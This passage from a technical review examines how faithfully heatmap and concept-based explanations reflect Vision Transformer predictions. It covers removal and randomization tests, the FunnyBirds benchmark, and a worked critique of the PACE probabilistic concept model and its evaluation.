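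An independent experiment also suggests this. In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) tested more than a dozen explanation methods on ViT-Base with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' average Faithfulness Correlations differed by at most 0.029.

Nishankar and colleagues instead check mainly whether relevance adds up to the class score and whether a map agrees with sampled Shapley values. Only the second check can detect a random map, because anyone can rescale random numbers to add up to the class score.

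Agreement with Shapley values does distinguish between explanation methods. On Swin, the rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.08, with an uncertainty of about ±0.06, so it was barely distinguishable from a random map. But Shapley values also depend on removing patches, so this criterion has the same problems as other removal-based tests.

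The model also affects whether any map can beat a random one. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used a frozen ViT and a small classifier to build detectors of AI-generated product photographs. They accepted a heatmap only if removing the region it highlighted lowered the detector's score more than removing the region chosen by a control that ignored the detector. The uncertainty interval for this difference also had to exclude zero. The controls were random noise, a blob in the centre and a map of the image's edges.

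The first detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no heatmap measurably beat noise. A heatmap can show little about an edit that the detector hardly reacts to. With a better detector, 12 of 17 heatmaps beat noise on edited photographs and 8 on fully generated ones. Attention rollout came third, while no variant of Grad-CAM beat noise. The centred blob never beat noise in this test, but it located the edited region as well as the best real heatmap.

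### Disagreement among metrics and among maps

Stassin and colleagues also compared 14 metrics, six of them meant to measure faithfulness. They ranked the explanation methods by each metric and found only one pair of metrics whose rankings agreed. Those two measure the average and the maximum change in a heatmap when slight noise is added to the image, so their agreement isn't surprising. The six faithfulness metrics mostly produced different rankings, so which method ranks best can depend on the metric a researcher chooses.

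Part of this disagreement may come from how they read the scores. Two of their faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping and selectivity, remove the highest-scoring regions first and measure the area under the prediction curve. They describe a high area as good for pixel flipping but a low area as good for selectivity, although a faithful map should give a low area in both.

The same problem affects their result for random maps, which scored poorly on all six metrics. This appears to contradict Wu and colleagues. But if a low area under the pixel-flipping curve was counted as poor, the random map's low score means that the prediction collapsed quickly, which would usually count as a success and would match what Wu and colleagues found.

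*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to ViTs. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best on most ViTs when the test was whether a map's peak fell inside a box around the object. Much of that lead disappeared when the test used the object's exact outline instead, because so many maps pass the box test. The paper also found that Faithfulness Correlation separates methods poorly, but its lead author and some of its co-authors also worked on HiLRP, so this finding adds less evidence than the result from Stassin and colleagues.

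Heatmaps from different methods also disagree with each other. Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability in AI-Based Applications*, applied six methods to one ViT, reduced each map to the regions it marked as important, and measured how much these regions overlapped. Overlap was low except between methods with similar algorithms. For example, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, also marked 61% of the area that LIME marked.

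One recommendation is to use at least one method based on gradients, one on perturbation and one on attention. Comparing their maps can show that a result depends on the method, but not which map is faithful. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit linear models, so they can agree because they share an error. Attention rollout and Integrated Gradients can disagree without either being wrong, because the first traces attention and the second measures effects on the class score.

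### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model and leaves the image alone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. This removes what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. In a second check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

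Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map after the weights were scrambled. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. These experiments included no ViTs, but they show that a convincing heatmap can come almost entirely from the photograph.

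For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled many layers. The correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost at once, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. This happens because the method multiplies by the input, so a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. A dark background therefore stays blank, and the object's outline remains visible.

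The check's main weakness is that a random map passes it perfectly. Each new random map has nothing in common with the previous one, so the random map ranked first among all methods in Stassin and colleagues' experiment. A method that fails the check may be ignoring the model, but passing is almost no evidence of faithfulness.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. That noise would change a gradient heatmap whether or not the original showed what the model had learned.

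*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the randomization check that scrambles layers starting from the output. That order creates a difficulty because scrambling the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. A map that reflects those earlier layers should therefore keep some of its structure, and nobody can say in advance how much. Attention rollout is an extreme case. It uses only attention weights, so scrambling the final classifier can't change its map, which is a failure only if the map is meant to explain the predicted class.

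Researchers have since applied the check to ViTs, with varying rigour. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) scrambles the linear layers in DeiT-Small's attention modules and shows pictures of its heatmaps degrading. *Playing the network backward* (2026) measures the similarity between maps, but its "full" randomisation of ViT-Base keeps the trained query, key and value matrices, the position vectors and the class token. A map that changes little under that procedure may still depend on the parts left unscrambled. The check is more informative for ViTs when researchers include the attention matrices and report the result after each layer.

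### Artificial birds with removable parts

Synthetic images avoid several of these problems because researchers can remove an object's parts without leaving a grey hole. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. They removed a random number of parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak falls within the model's training distribution.

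They removed each part in turn and compared the fall in the class score with the heatmap's total for that part. Their published score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so a score of 0.5 means no relationship. The table shows the scores for ViT-Base converted back to $\rho$.

The second test used heatmaps for two other classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The heatmap for each class should favour the pair that belongs to it, and guessing would succeed half the time. RISE scores pixels by covering random areas of the image many times.

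| Method | Correlation with effect of removing parts | Favours the right class's parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| RISE | 0.58 | 75% |
| Attention rollout | 0.52 | not applicable |
| Gradients with relevance | 0.48 | 95% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 48% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 91% |
| Input times gradient | 0.02 | 67% |

Multiplying the input by its gradient gives almost no information about which part matters more. The top three methods' scores are too close to rank, because retraining the ViT with a different random seed changed the correlation by up to 0.06 for the two methods Hesse and colleagues checked.

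Grad-CAM ranks the parts with moderate accuracy but does no better than chance when the class changes. Stassin and colleagues found something similar on photographs, where Grad-CAM produced the same map for two different classes. The implementation might be at fault, because if the software takes gradients at the final patch embeddings of a ViT that classifies from its class token, those gradients are zero for every class. Yet Grad-CAM located objects very well on ViT-Base in the HiLRP comparison, so a method can evidently find the object without explaining the choice of class.

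Chefer and colleagues' combination of gradients and relevance does well on both measures, and it also scores above Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on SaCo for every number of groups. The two tests use different images and different ways of removing evidence, so their agreement supports the method more than either result alone.

However, the part totals may be biased toward large parts. Hesse and colleagues add up the heatmap's scores within each part, so a uniform map, with the same score everywhere, would rank the parts by size. If large parts also tend to affect the model's prediction more, the uniform map would get a positive correlation despite containing no information about the prediction. Broad maps, such as rollout's, might benefit from this bias, so a uniform map would be a useful control alongside a random one.

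Removing parts one at a time also misses redundancy. In another test, Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that a map marked as important. The ViT's prediction stayed the same in 92% of cases for Chefer and colleagues' method, 80% for rollout and 59% for input times gradient. The test images, cartoon birds on uninformative backgrounds, are much simpler than photographs, so a poor result here is stronger evidence against a method than a good result is for it.

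## How does a probabilistic model explain predictions through concepts over patches?

Removal tests can check where the influential patches are, but not what about them mattered. Concept explanations are meant to fill this gap. PACE, Wang and colleagues' method, gives every patch a probability for each of 100 learned concepts and describes the whole image as a mixture of these concepts. It adapts topic models, which are statistical models that find themes in large collections of text.

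### From documents to images

The classic topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. A topic about sport might give "goal" a high probability and "senate" a very low one. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set out the steps by which a document arises under LDA:

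1. Draw the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, for example 70% sport and 30% politics.
2. Draw the number of words.
3. For each word, draw a topic according to the proportions, then draw the word itself from that topic.

The steps assign a probability to every possible document, although people don't write this way. Software can then search for the topics and proportions that make the real documents most probable. The search needs no labels because words that often appear in the same documents end up in the same topic.

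The Dirichlet distribution in the first step is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per topic, and a topic's average share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. When the parameters are well below 1, most draws give nearly all of the total to a few topics. The parameters also act like extra word counts added to the observed ones. If two topics each have a parameter of 0.1, a document with seven sport words and three politics words has an expected sport share of 7.1/10.2, or about 0.70.

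PACE treats an image as a document and each patch embedding as a word. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, though, while an embedding is a list of 768 numbers that practically never repeats. PACE therefore replaces each topic's table of word probabilities with a Gaussian distribution over embeddings:

$$\mathcal N(e\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left[-\tfrac12(e-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(e-\mu_k)\right].$$

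Here $e$ is an embedding of length $d$, $\mu_k$ is the centre of concept $k$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes how far the concept's embeddings spread in each direction. When $d=768$, each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a concept needs at least 769 embeddings for its matrix to be invertible.

LDA ignores word order, and PACE likewise ignores the arrangement of patches. Shuffling the embeddings together with their attention weights would leave the image's mixture unchanged. Position matters only to the extent that the ViT has already encoded it in the embeddings.

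### Five requirements for an explanation

Wang and colleagues designed PACE to meet five requirements. They write $\theta$ for an image's concept mixture, a list of $K$ numbers that sum to 1.

- Faithfulness: the ViT's predicted class should be recoverable from $\theta$.
- Stability: $\theta$ should change little when someone crops or recolours the image. The measure is $\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert/\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\theta'$ is the mixture for the altered copy. Moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) gives about 0.20.
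- Sparsity: most entries of $\theta$ should be close to zero.
- Multi-level structure: the method should describe concepts across the dataset, in each image and in each patch.
- Parsimony: the total number of concepts $K$ should be small.

A set of concepts can give sparse mixtures without being parsimonious. For example, if three images each use a different single concept and a fourth concept is the average of those three, every mixture is sparse but the fourth concept is redundant.

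Only faithfulness involves the model's prediction. A method that gave every image the mixture (1, 0, 0, …) would be perfectly stable and very sparse but explain nothing. A concept that only occurs alongside the real evidence can still satisfy the faithfulness requirement, as body shape did for the bird classifier.

### How PACE models an image

Like LDA, PACE specifies a process that could have produced the data. For an image with $J$ patches:

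1. Draw the image's mixture $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha$.
2. For each patch $j$, draw one concept $z_j$ according to $\theta$.
3. Draw the patch's embedding $e_j$ from that concept's Gaussian, $J\cdot a_j$ times, where $a_j$ is the class token's attention weight on the patch in the last layer, averaged over heads.
4. Draw the ViT's predicted class from the share of patches that belong to each concept.
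5. Draw a yes-or-no indicator for whether the image and an altered copy come from the same original.

The third step turns attention into a count. A patch with average attention counts as one observation of its embedding, and a patch with twice the average counts as two observations of the same embedding. These repetitions are fictional, since the ViT produces only one embedding per patch. For a count of 1.5, the model raises the Gaussian density to the power 1.5.

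This choice relies on the questionable assumption that a patch matters in proportion to the attention it receives, which was false in the earlier three-patch example. If high-norm background patches attract a lot of attention, PACE counts them many times and moves the concept centres towards them.

For the fourth step, let $\bar z$ be the list of concept shares. If four of ten patches belong to the first concept, its first entry is 0.4. The probability of class $n$ is

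$$p(\hat y=n\mid\bar z)=\frac{\exp(\eta_n\cdot\bar z)}{\sum_{n'}\exp(\eta_{n'}\cdot\bar z)},$$

where $\eta_n$ contains one learned weight per concept. This is a small linear classifier inside the explanation, and it rewards concepts that help to predict what the ViT predicted. It counts every patch equally, however, so a patch with half of the attention has no more say here than one with almost none.

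The last step comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. PACE multiplies the concept shares of an image and its altered copy entry by entry, weights the products with a learned vector $\beta$, and compares the result with the same calculation for other images. As printed, the formula has the matching pair in the numerator but only the other images in the denominator, so its "probability" can exceed 1. For example, the formula gives 3.6 when $\beta=(2,2)$, both images in the matching pair have shares of (0.9, 0.1), and the only other image has shares of (0.1, 0.9). Adding the matching pair to the denominator gives 0.78.

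Wang and colleagues describe the embeddings that PACE models as an output of the ViT, which suggests they come from the final layer. Patch vectors in that layer can no longer affect a prediction read from the class token. The attention weights in step 3, however, apply to the vectors one layer earlier. The paper gives $J$ as 197 for ViT-Base, which has 196 patches. The extra vector may be the class token, in which case one of the "words" is the vector from which the ViT computes its prediction.

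### Three levels of explanation

At the dataset level, PACE explains each concept by its centre and covariance. Wang and colleagues visualise a concept by showing the patches whose embeddings lie closest to its centre. On synthetic images where red or yellow squares indicate one class and green or blue squares the other, the four leading concepts matched the four colours.

The explanation for a whole image is its mixture of concepts. For a synthetic image that was mostly blue with a little green, the mixture gave most weight to the blue concept and less to the green one. Each patch also has its own concept probabilities. In a photograph of a pincushion flower, a patch near the top belonged mainly to a concept of green stems and leaves, and one in the middle to a concept of purple petals.

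People name the concepts. For the black-footed albatross, a seabird, the three leading concepts contained patches that Wang and colleagues labelled as ocean background, brown feather and long wing. They call these features crucial for classifying the bird, but the concepts alone aren't enough evidence for that, because photographs of albatrosses usually contain ocean whether or not the ViT uses it.

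### Inferring the concepts

To explain an image, PACE needs the posterior, which is the probability of each possible concept mixture and assignment of patches to concepts, given the observed embeddings. By Bayes' rule, this is the joint probability of the mixture, assignments and embeddings divided by the total probability of the embeddings. That total includes every way to assign 196 patches to 100 concepts, about $10^{392}$ combinations. It can't be split into a separate small sum for each patch because all the patches share an unknown mixture.

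Variational inference gets around this by choosing a simpler distribution with adjustable parameters and moving it as close to the posterior as possible. PACE uses

$$q(\theta,z)=\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\theta\mid\gamma)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{Categorical}(z_j\mid\phi_j).$$

The number $\phi_{jk}$ is the approximate probability that patch $j$ belongs to concept $k$, and $\gamma$ describes the image's mixture of concepts. This form treats the patches as independent of one another and of the mixture, although they are dependent in the true posterior.

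Nobody can measure the distance to the posterior directly without the intractable total. But the following identity holds for any $q$:

$$\log p(e)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(e,\theta,z)-\log q(\theta,z)\bigr]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\Vert\,p(\theta,z\mid e)\bigr).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the posterior and is never negative. If the concepts stay fixed, the left side is constant, so raising the evidence lower bound reduces the divergence by the same amount. The bound contains only quantities a computer can evaluate or approximate.

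PACE's bound also includes the predicted class and the same-image indicator, and Wang and colleagues split it into three terms, $L_e+L_f+L_s$. The embedding term $L_e$ is high when each patch lies near the concepts to which it probably belongs, and it includes penalties that keep $q$ close to the Dirichlet prior. The label term is

$$L_f\approx\eta_{\hat y}\cdot\bar\phi-\log\sum_n\exp(\eta_n\cdot\bar\phi),$$

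where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the patches' concept probabilities and $\hat y$ is the class the ViT predicted. It is high when the small linear classifier gives that class a high probability. The stability term $L_s$ has the same form and is high when an image's concepts resemble those of its altered copy more than those of other images.

Setting the derivatives of the bound to zero gives rules for updating the parameters. The printed rule for the patch assignments is

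$$\phi_{jk}\propto\frac{1}{|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Bigl[\Psi(\gamma_k)-\Psi\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{k'}\gamma_{k'}\bigr)-\tfrac12a_j(e_j-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(e_j-\mu_k)+\tfrac1J(F_k+S)\Bigr].$$

After computing the right side for every concept, PACE rescales the results so that they sum to 1 for each patch. $\Psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The difference between the two $\Psi$ terms is the average of $\log\theta_k$ under the current mixture, so it favours concepts that are already common in the image. The next part penalises distance from the concept's centre, and $F_k$ and $S$ are the contributions of the label and stability terms. The mixture then follows from

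$$\gamma_k=\alpha_k+\sum_j\phi_{jk}a_j .$$

PACE alternates between these two updates for each image. After a pass over the training images, it updates the concepts themselves:

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}},\qquad
\Sigma_k=\frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}(e_{mj}-\mu_k)(e_{mj}-\mu_k)^{\top}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}},$$

where $m$ numbers the images. Each centre is an average of all embeddings, weighted by attention and by the probability of belonging to the concept. The whole cycle repeats for a set number of passes over the data. To explain a new image, PACE keeps the concepts fixed and updates only $\phi$ and $\gamma$. The ViT's prediction is one of the inputs at this stage too, so PACE computes the explanation with knowledge of the answer it is supposed to account for.

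### One update by hand

In a simple example, an image has three patches, each with a single number as its embedding, and the model has two concepts with centres at 0 and 3 and a variance of 1. The prior is 0.1 for each concept, the starting mixture is equal, and the example leaves out the label and stability terms.

For patch 1, the squared distances to the two centres are 0.04 and 7.84. Multiplying each by half the patch's attention weight gives 0.01 and 1.96. The exponentials of −0.01 and −1.96 are 0.990 and 0.141, so the probability of the first concept is 0.990/1.131, or 0.875.

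| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of concept 1 | 0.875 | 0.237 | 0.500 |
| Probability of concept 2 | 0.125 | 0.763 | 0.500 |

Patch 2 is just as close to the second centre as patch 1 is to the first, but its assignment is less certain because it receives less attention. The mixture parameters are

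$$\gamma_1=0.1+0.5(0.875)+0.3(0.237)+0.2(0.5)\approx0.709,\qquad\gamma_2\approx0.491,$$

which gives a mixture of about 0.59 to 0.41. If this were the only image in the dataset, the concept update would then move the centres from 0 and 3 to about 0.72 and 2.05, and the variances to 0.80 and 0.95.

The label term would change these assignments. Suppose the ViT predicted the first of two classes, and the linear classifier has weights (2, 0) for that class and (0, 2) for the other. The label then moves patch 3 from 0.50 to about 0.65 in favour of the first concept. The printed update divides the label term by the number of patches, so in an image with 196 patches the same weights would move the patch only to about 0.502. The label therefore has little influence on a patch unless the learned weights are very large.

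### The printed equations don't fit together

The generative process counts a patch $J\cdot a_j$ times, but the updates use only $a_j$. The factor $J$ cancels in the formulas for centres and covariances, but not in those for the patch assignments and the mixture. Attention weights sum to about 1, so without $J$ a whole image counts as one observation. With 100 concepts and a prior of 0.1 for each, the prior would count as ten observations, and about 91% of every image's mixture would come from the prior.

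Leaving out $J$ also makes the patch assignments closer to uniform. Suppose two concepts have unit variance and their centres differ by half a standard deviation in each of 768 dimensions. A typical patch from one concept is assigned to it with probability close to 100% if the patch counts once, but only 62% if it counts 1/196 times.

PACE's update rule for the mixture also doesn't match its generative process. In that process, a patch draws its concept once, however much attention it gets, so each patch should add $\phi_{jk}$ to $\gamma_k$ without an attention weight. The printed rule for $\gamma$ includes that weight, which fits a different process where every repetition of a patch draws its own concept. But under that process, the rule for the patch assignments would have no attention weight. PACE's two rules therefore belong to different models, and alternating between them is not guaranteed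 to improve either model's objective.

Continuing the example until the numbers stop changing shows how much this can matter.

| Update rules | Mixture after one pass | Final mixture | Final probability that patch 2 belongs to concept 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As printed, with attention alone | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.92 / 0.08 | over 0.99 |
| As printed, but with $J$ times attention | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.07 |
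| One concept per patch, $J$ times attention | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.03 |
| One concept per repetition, $J$ times attention | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.04 |

With the printed rules, patch 2 ends up in the first concept although it lies almost at the centre of the second. The first concept has a slight lead after one pass, and this lead grows with every further pass because the distances have too little weight to offset it. A start that strongly favoured the second concept would have put all three patches in that concept instead. Real embeddings have more dimensions and usually larger gaps between concepts, so they may not collapse into one concept like this, but the example shows that the scale of the counts matters.

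The determinant $|\Sigma_k|$ causes a similar problem. The objective multiplies the whole log density by the count, so the count should multiply the determinant term as well as the distance, but the printed update leaves the determinant term unscaled. For example, two concepts might have the same centre, one with a variance of 1 in each of 768 dimensions and the other with a variance of 1.1. A typical patch from the wider concept with a count of 1 belongs to that concept with a probability of about 86%. If its count is instead an attention weight of 1/196, the printed update assigns it to the narrower concept with near certainty.

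Finally, the stability contribution $S$ has no concept index, so it is the same for every concept and cancels when PACE rescales the probabilities. It therefore has no effect on the assignments. Differentiating $L_s$ correctly gives each concept its own contribution, whose first term is $\beta_k\bar\phi'_k$, where $\bar\phi'$ belongs to the altered copy. If the copy has concept shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and $\beta=(1,1)$, the first terms are 0.8 and 0.2, while the printed formula adds 1.0 to both concepts.

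These could be errors in the paper and not in the software. Wang and colleagues trained PACE with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, and automatic differentiation of the objective would handle the stability term correctly. But anyone who implements PACE from the printed updates would get a different method from the one the text describes.

### What the probabilities mean

The 0.875 for patch 1 is the probability under the fitted model that the patch came from the first concept, assuming the two Gaussians, the mixture and the counts are right. It is not the concept's share of the patch's influence, or the probability that the ViT used the concept, since the ViT's computation has no random step here.

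In PACE, each patch belongs to exactly one concept, so patch 3's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that the two concepts are equally likely, not that the patch blends them. This assumption fits badly with leakage between patches, which mixes information from several patches into one embedding. The continuous topic model of Girrbach and Akata can represent such a mixture because it builds an embedding as a sum of contributions from several topics. They derive the training objective of sparse autoencoders from this model, but they apply it to one embedding per image rather than to separate patches.

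The probabilities also measure only how well a concept fits a patch relative to the other concepts. A patch with an embedding of 30 resembles neither concept, since it lies 27 standard deviations from the nearer centre. With an attention weight of 0.2, the printed update still assigns it to the second concept with a probability above 0.999, because the first centre is even further away. A patch can therefore receive a high probability whether it is typical of a concept or unlike anything in the training data. Reporting the density alongside the probability would distinguish the two cases.

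For the image, the Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about the concept mixture, but its width depends on how many observations the image is treated as. With a first-concept share of about 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.33 if the image is treated as one observation and about 0.035 if it is treated as 196. The usual summary, $\gamma$ divided by its sum, omits this width.

### The same model for language

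*Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VALC, a related method for language models such as BERT. VALC shares PACE's Dirichlet mixture, Gaussian concepts and attention-based counts, but it lacks the label and stability terms, so its concepts describe the embeddings without regard to what the model predicted.

VALC's paper gives the count as the text's length times the attention weight. The count appears in the updates for the mixture, centres and covariances, but it cancels in the update for word assignments because it is a factor common to all concepts. These updates match the last row of the table above, so they belong to one coherent model, although the paper's stated objective implies slightly different updates.

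Wang and colleagues also edited the language model's embeddings. They approximated an embedding as a weighted average of the concept centres, subtracted one concept's contribution, and passed the result to the classifier. On a collection of newsgroup posts, editing raised accuracy from 51.3% to 62.5%, while removing a random concept gave 51.1%.

The random control is too weak to show that VALC found the concepts that matter. According to the printed algorithm, the editing step tests each concept and keeps the one that brings the classifier closest to the correct label. Choosing the best of 100 edits this way should improve accuracy even if the directions mean little. A fairer control would choose the best of 100 random directions by the same rule. The other methods compared came close to VALC on the newsgroup posts, with 60.8 to 61.9%, and one of them did better than VALC on news articles.

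### Other probabilistic models over patches

A mixture model can also make the prediction itself. In *ComFe*, Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024) attach such a model to a frozen ViT. They rescale every patch embedding to length 1 and use von Mises–Fisher distributions, which play the role of Gaussians for directions. A small transformer summarises the patches of each image as five regions, and the model compares these with learned prototypes of each class. The class probability for a patch with embedding $z_i$ is

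$$p(\nu\mid z_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}p(\nu\mid P_j)\,p(P_j\mid z_i),$$

where $\nu$ is the class and $P_j$ is region $j$. If a patch belongs to one region with probability 0.6 and to another with 0.4, and these regions indicate "waterbird" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the patch gets 0.58. The image's score for a class is the highest score of any patch.

The regions and prototypes are part of ComFe's computation, so no surrogate has to recover them afterwards. However, ComFe replaces the ViT's classifier, so it can't explain the original classifier's predictions. Leakage between patches can also still affect ComFe's patch scores.

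*PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an uncertain answer from a lack of evidence. It takes patch embeddings from CLIP and estimates how much of each patch belongs to an object named in a text query. For each patch, it outputs a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two categories, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The estimate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the "vacuity" is $2/(\alpha+\beta)$.

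Parameters of (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give an estimate of 0.5, but the vacuity is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A patch at the border of the object can thus have strong evidence for an intermediate value, whereas a query for an absent object should leave every patch near (1, 1). PACE's patch probabilities don't distinguish these cases. But Nautiyal and colleagues train PROVE on object outlines, so its maps estimate where an object is rather than which patches CLIP used.

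The best evidence that a concept is more than a centre in embedding space comes from an experiment on a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, fitted a Gaussian to the CLIP patch embeddings of each of 73 kinds of object, using about 500 patches per kind. In 150 photographs, Bhattacharjee then replaced the embeddings of the patches covering one object with random draws from another object's Gaussian and asked the model for a caption.

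| What replaced the object's embeddings | Captions that named the new object |
|---|---:|
| Copies of the concept's mean | 2.0% |
| Mean plus equal random variation in all directions | 13.3% |
| Mean plus a covariance shared by all concepts | 36.0% |
| Mean plus the concept's own covariance | 60.0% |
| Embeddings from a real object of that kind | 50.0% |

Variation in four directions was enough to reach 59.3%. In one experiment that combined the mean of one concept with the covariance of another, the covariance's concept appeared in captions more often than the mean's (35.3% against 22.7%), though the difference was not statistically significant when the two concepts swapped roles. These results support modeling the spread of a concept, as PACE does, and suggest that most of the 295,296 numbers in a full covariance matrix may be unnecessary.

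However, these Gaussians came from labelled objects, and the language model takes the patch embeddings directly as input. PACE has to learn its concepts without labels, and the classifiers it explains may not use the embeddings it models. A comparable test for PACE would insert samples from its concepts before the last attention step and check whether the ViT's prediction changes as the explanation implies.

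## Do the experiments show that the probabilistic explanations are faithful?

A simple classifier can often recover the ViT's predicted class from PACE's explanations, and this is the evidence that they are faithful. Wang and colleagues tested this on ViT-Base with one artificial dataset, Color, and three sets of photographs. Color has 2,000 images, each a 2-by-2 grid of colours enlarged to full size, with some noise added. The photographs show 102 kinds of flower (Flower), 196 car models (Cars) and 200 bird species (CUB). PACE learned 100 concepts on each dataset.

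The faithfulness scores below are the accuracy of that classifier, a logistic regression, on test images. Wang and colleagues compared PACE with SHAP, LIME, plain gradients ("saliency"), AGI and CRAFT. SHAP estimates Shapley values, AGI adds up gradients between the image and altered versions that fool the model, and CRAFT factorises the network's activations into concepts. The last two columns of the table are averages over the four datasets.

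| Method | Color | Flower | Cars | CUB | Stability (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| AGI | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
| CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

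PACE's average faithfulness is 0.72, against 0.64 for saliency. PACE leads on Flower and CUB, and the two methods tie on Color and Cars. The test sets are large enough that the choice of test images can't explain the lead, but there is only one score per dataset, so we can't tell how much PACE's scores would vary between training runs.

Wang and colleagues call a score of 0.50 very high for datasets with about 200 classes. That is far better than guessing, which would be right about 0.5% of the time. But on CUB, the explanation and the fitted linear rule would still give the wrong class for 44% of the birds. The higher score on Flower doesn't show that PACE explains flowers better, because Flower has half as many classes and about 70 training images per class, compared with 30 on CUB.

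### Stability and sparsity

Cropping or recolouring an image changes PACE's mixtures by about 5% on Cars and CUB. The paper doesn't report how much the mixtures differ between images, so we can't tell whether this change is small by comparison. Suppose one species typically has the mixture (0.52, 0.48) and another has (0.48, 0.52). By the same formula, the two species differ by 0.08, so a change of 0.05 within one image would be more than half the difference between species. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, since a logistic regression can amplify small differences.

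The stability measure may also give the other methods worse scores when only the scale of their attributions changes. If altering an image doubles every attribution but leaves the pattern the same, the score is 1.0, far worse than any of PACE's scores. PACE's mixtures always sum to 1, so their scale can't change. Wang and colleagues mention normalising the other methods' outputs for the sparsity score but not for stability.

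Sparsity is the fraction of concepts whose share is less than a tenth of the average, or below 0.001 when there are 100 concepts. PACE scores 0.63 on CUB, so a typical bird image has 37 concepts above that threshold. On Flower and Cars, where LIME scores slightly better than PACE, about half of the 100 concepts are above it. The paper's illustrations, by contrast, show three or four concepts at a time.

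The sparsity scores also help resolve the inconsistency in PACE's printed equations. If the software had counted a whole image as one observation, with a prior of 0.1 per concept, every concept would have received a share of at least 0.009. Sparsity would then have been zero on every dataset, so the software must have used larger counts or a smaller prior.

### Recovering a label is not finding its cause

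A method could get a perfect faithfulness score by only re-encoding the ViT's predictions, without any other information about the birds. It could assign each of the 200 species its own pair of concepts (100 concepts form 4,950 pairs) and give every image an equal mixture of the two concepts for its predicted species. A logistic regression could then recover every prediction from the mixtures. Sparsity would be 0.98, and an image's mixture would change only if its prediction did.

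An explanation can also score well by describing the photograph and not the model. If a ViT classifies 90% of the test birds correctly, then a list that identifies the true species would recover about 90% of its predictions, even if the list came from a different network. The ViT's mistakes would be more informative, because a description of the bird would lead to the true species even when the ViT predicts another. If the ViT takes an albatross for a gull, a faithful explanation should lead to "gull". Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the ViT's mistakes separately, or the ViT's own accuracy on these datasets.

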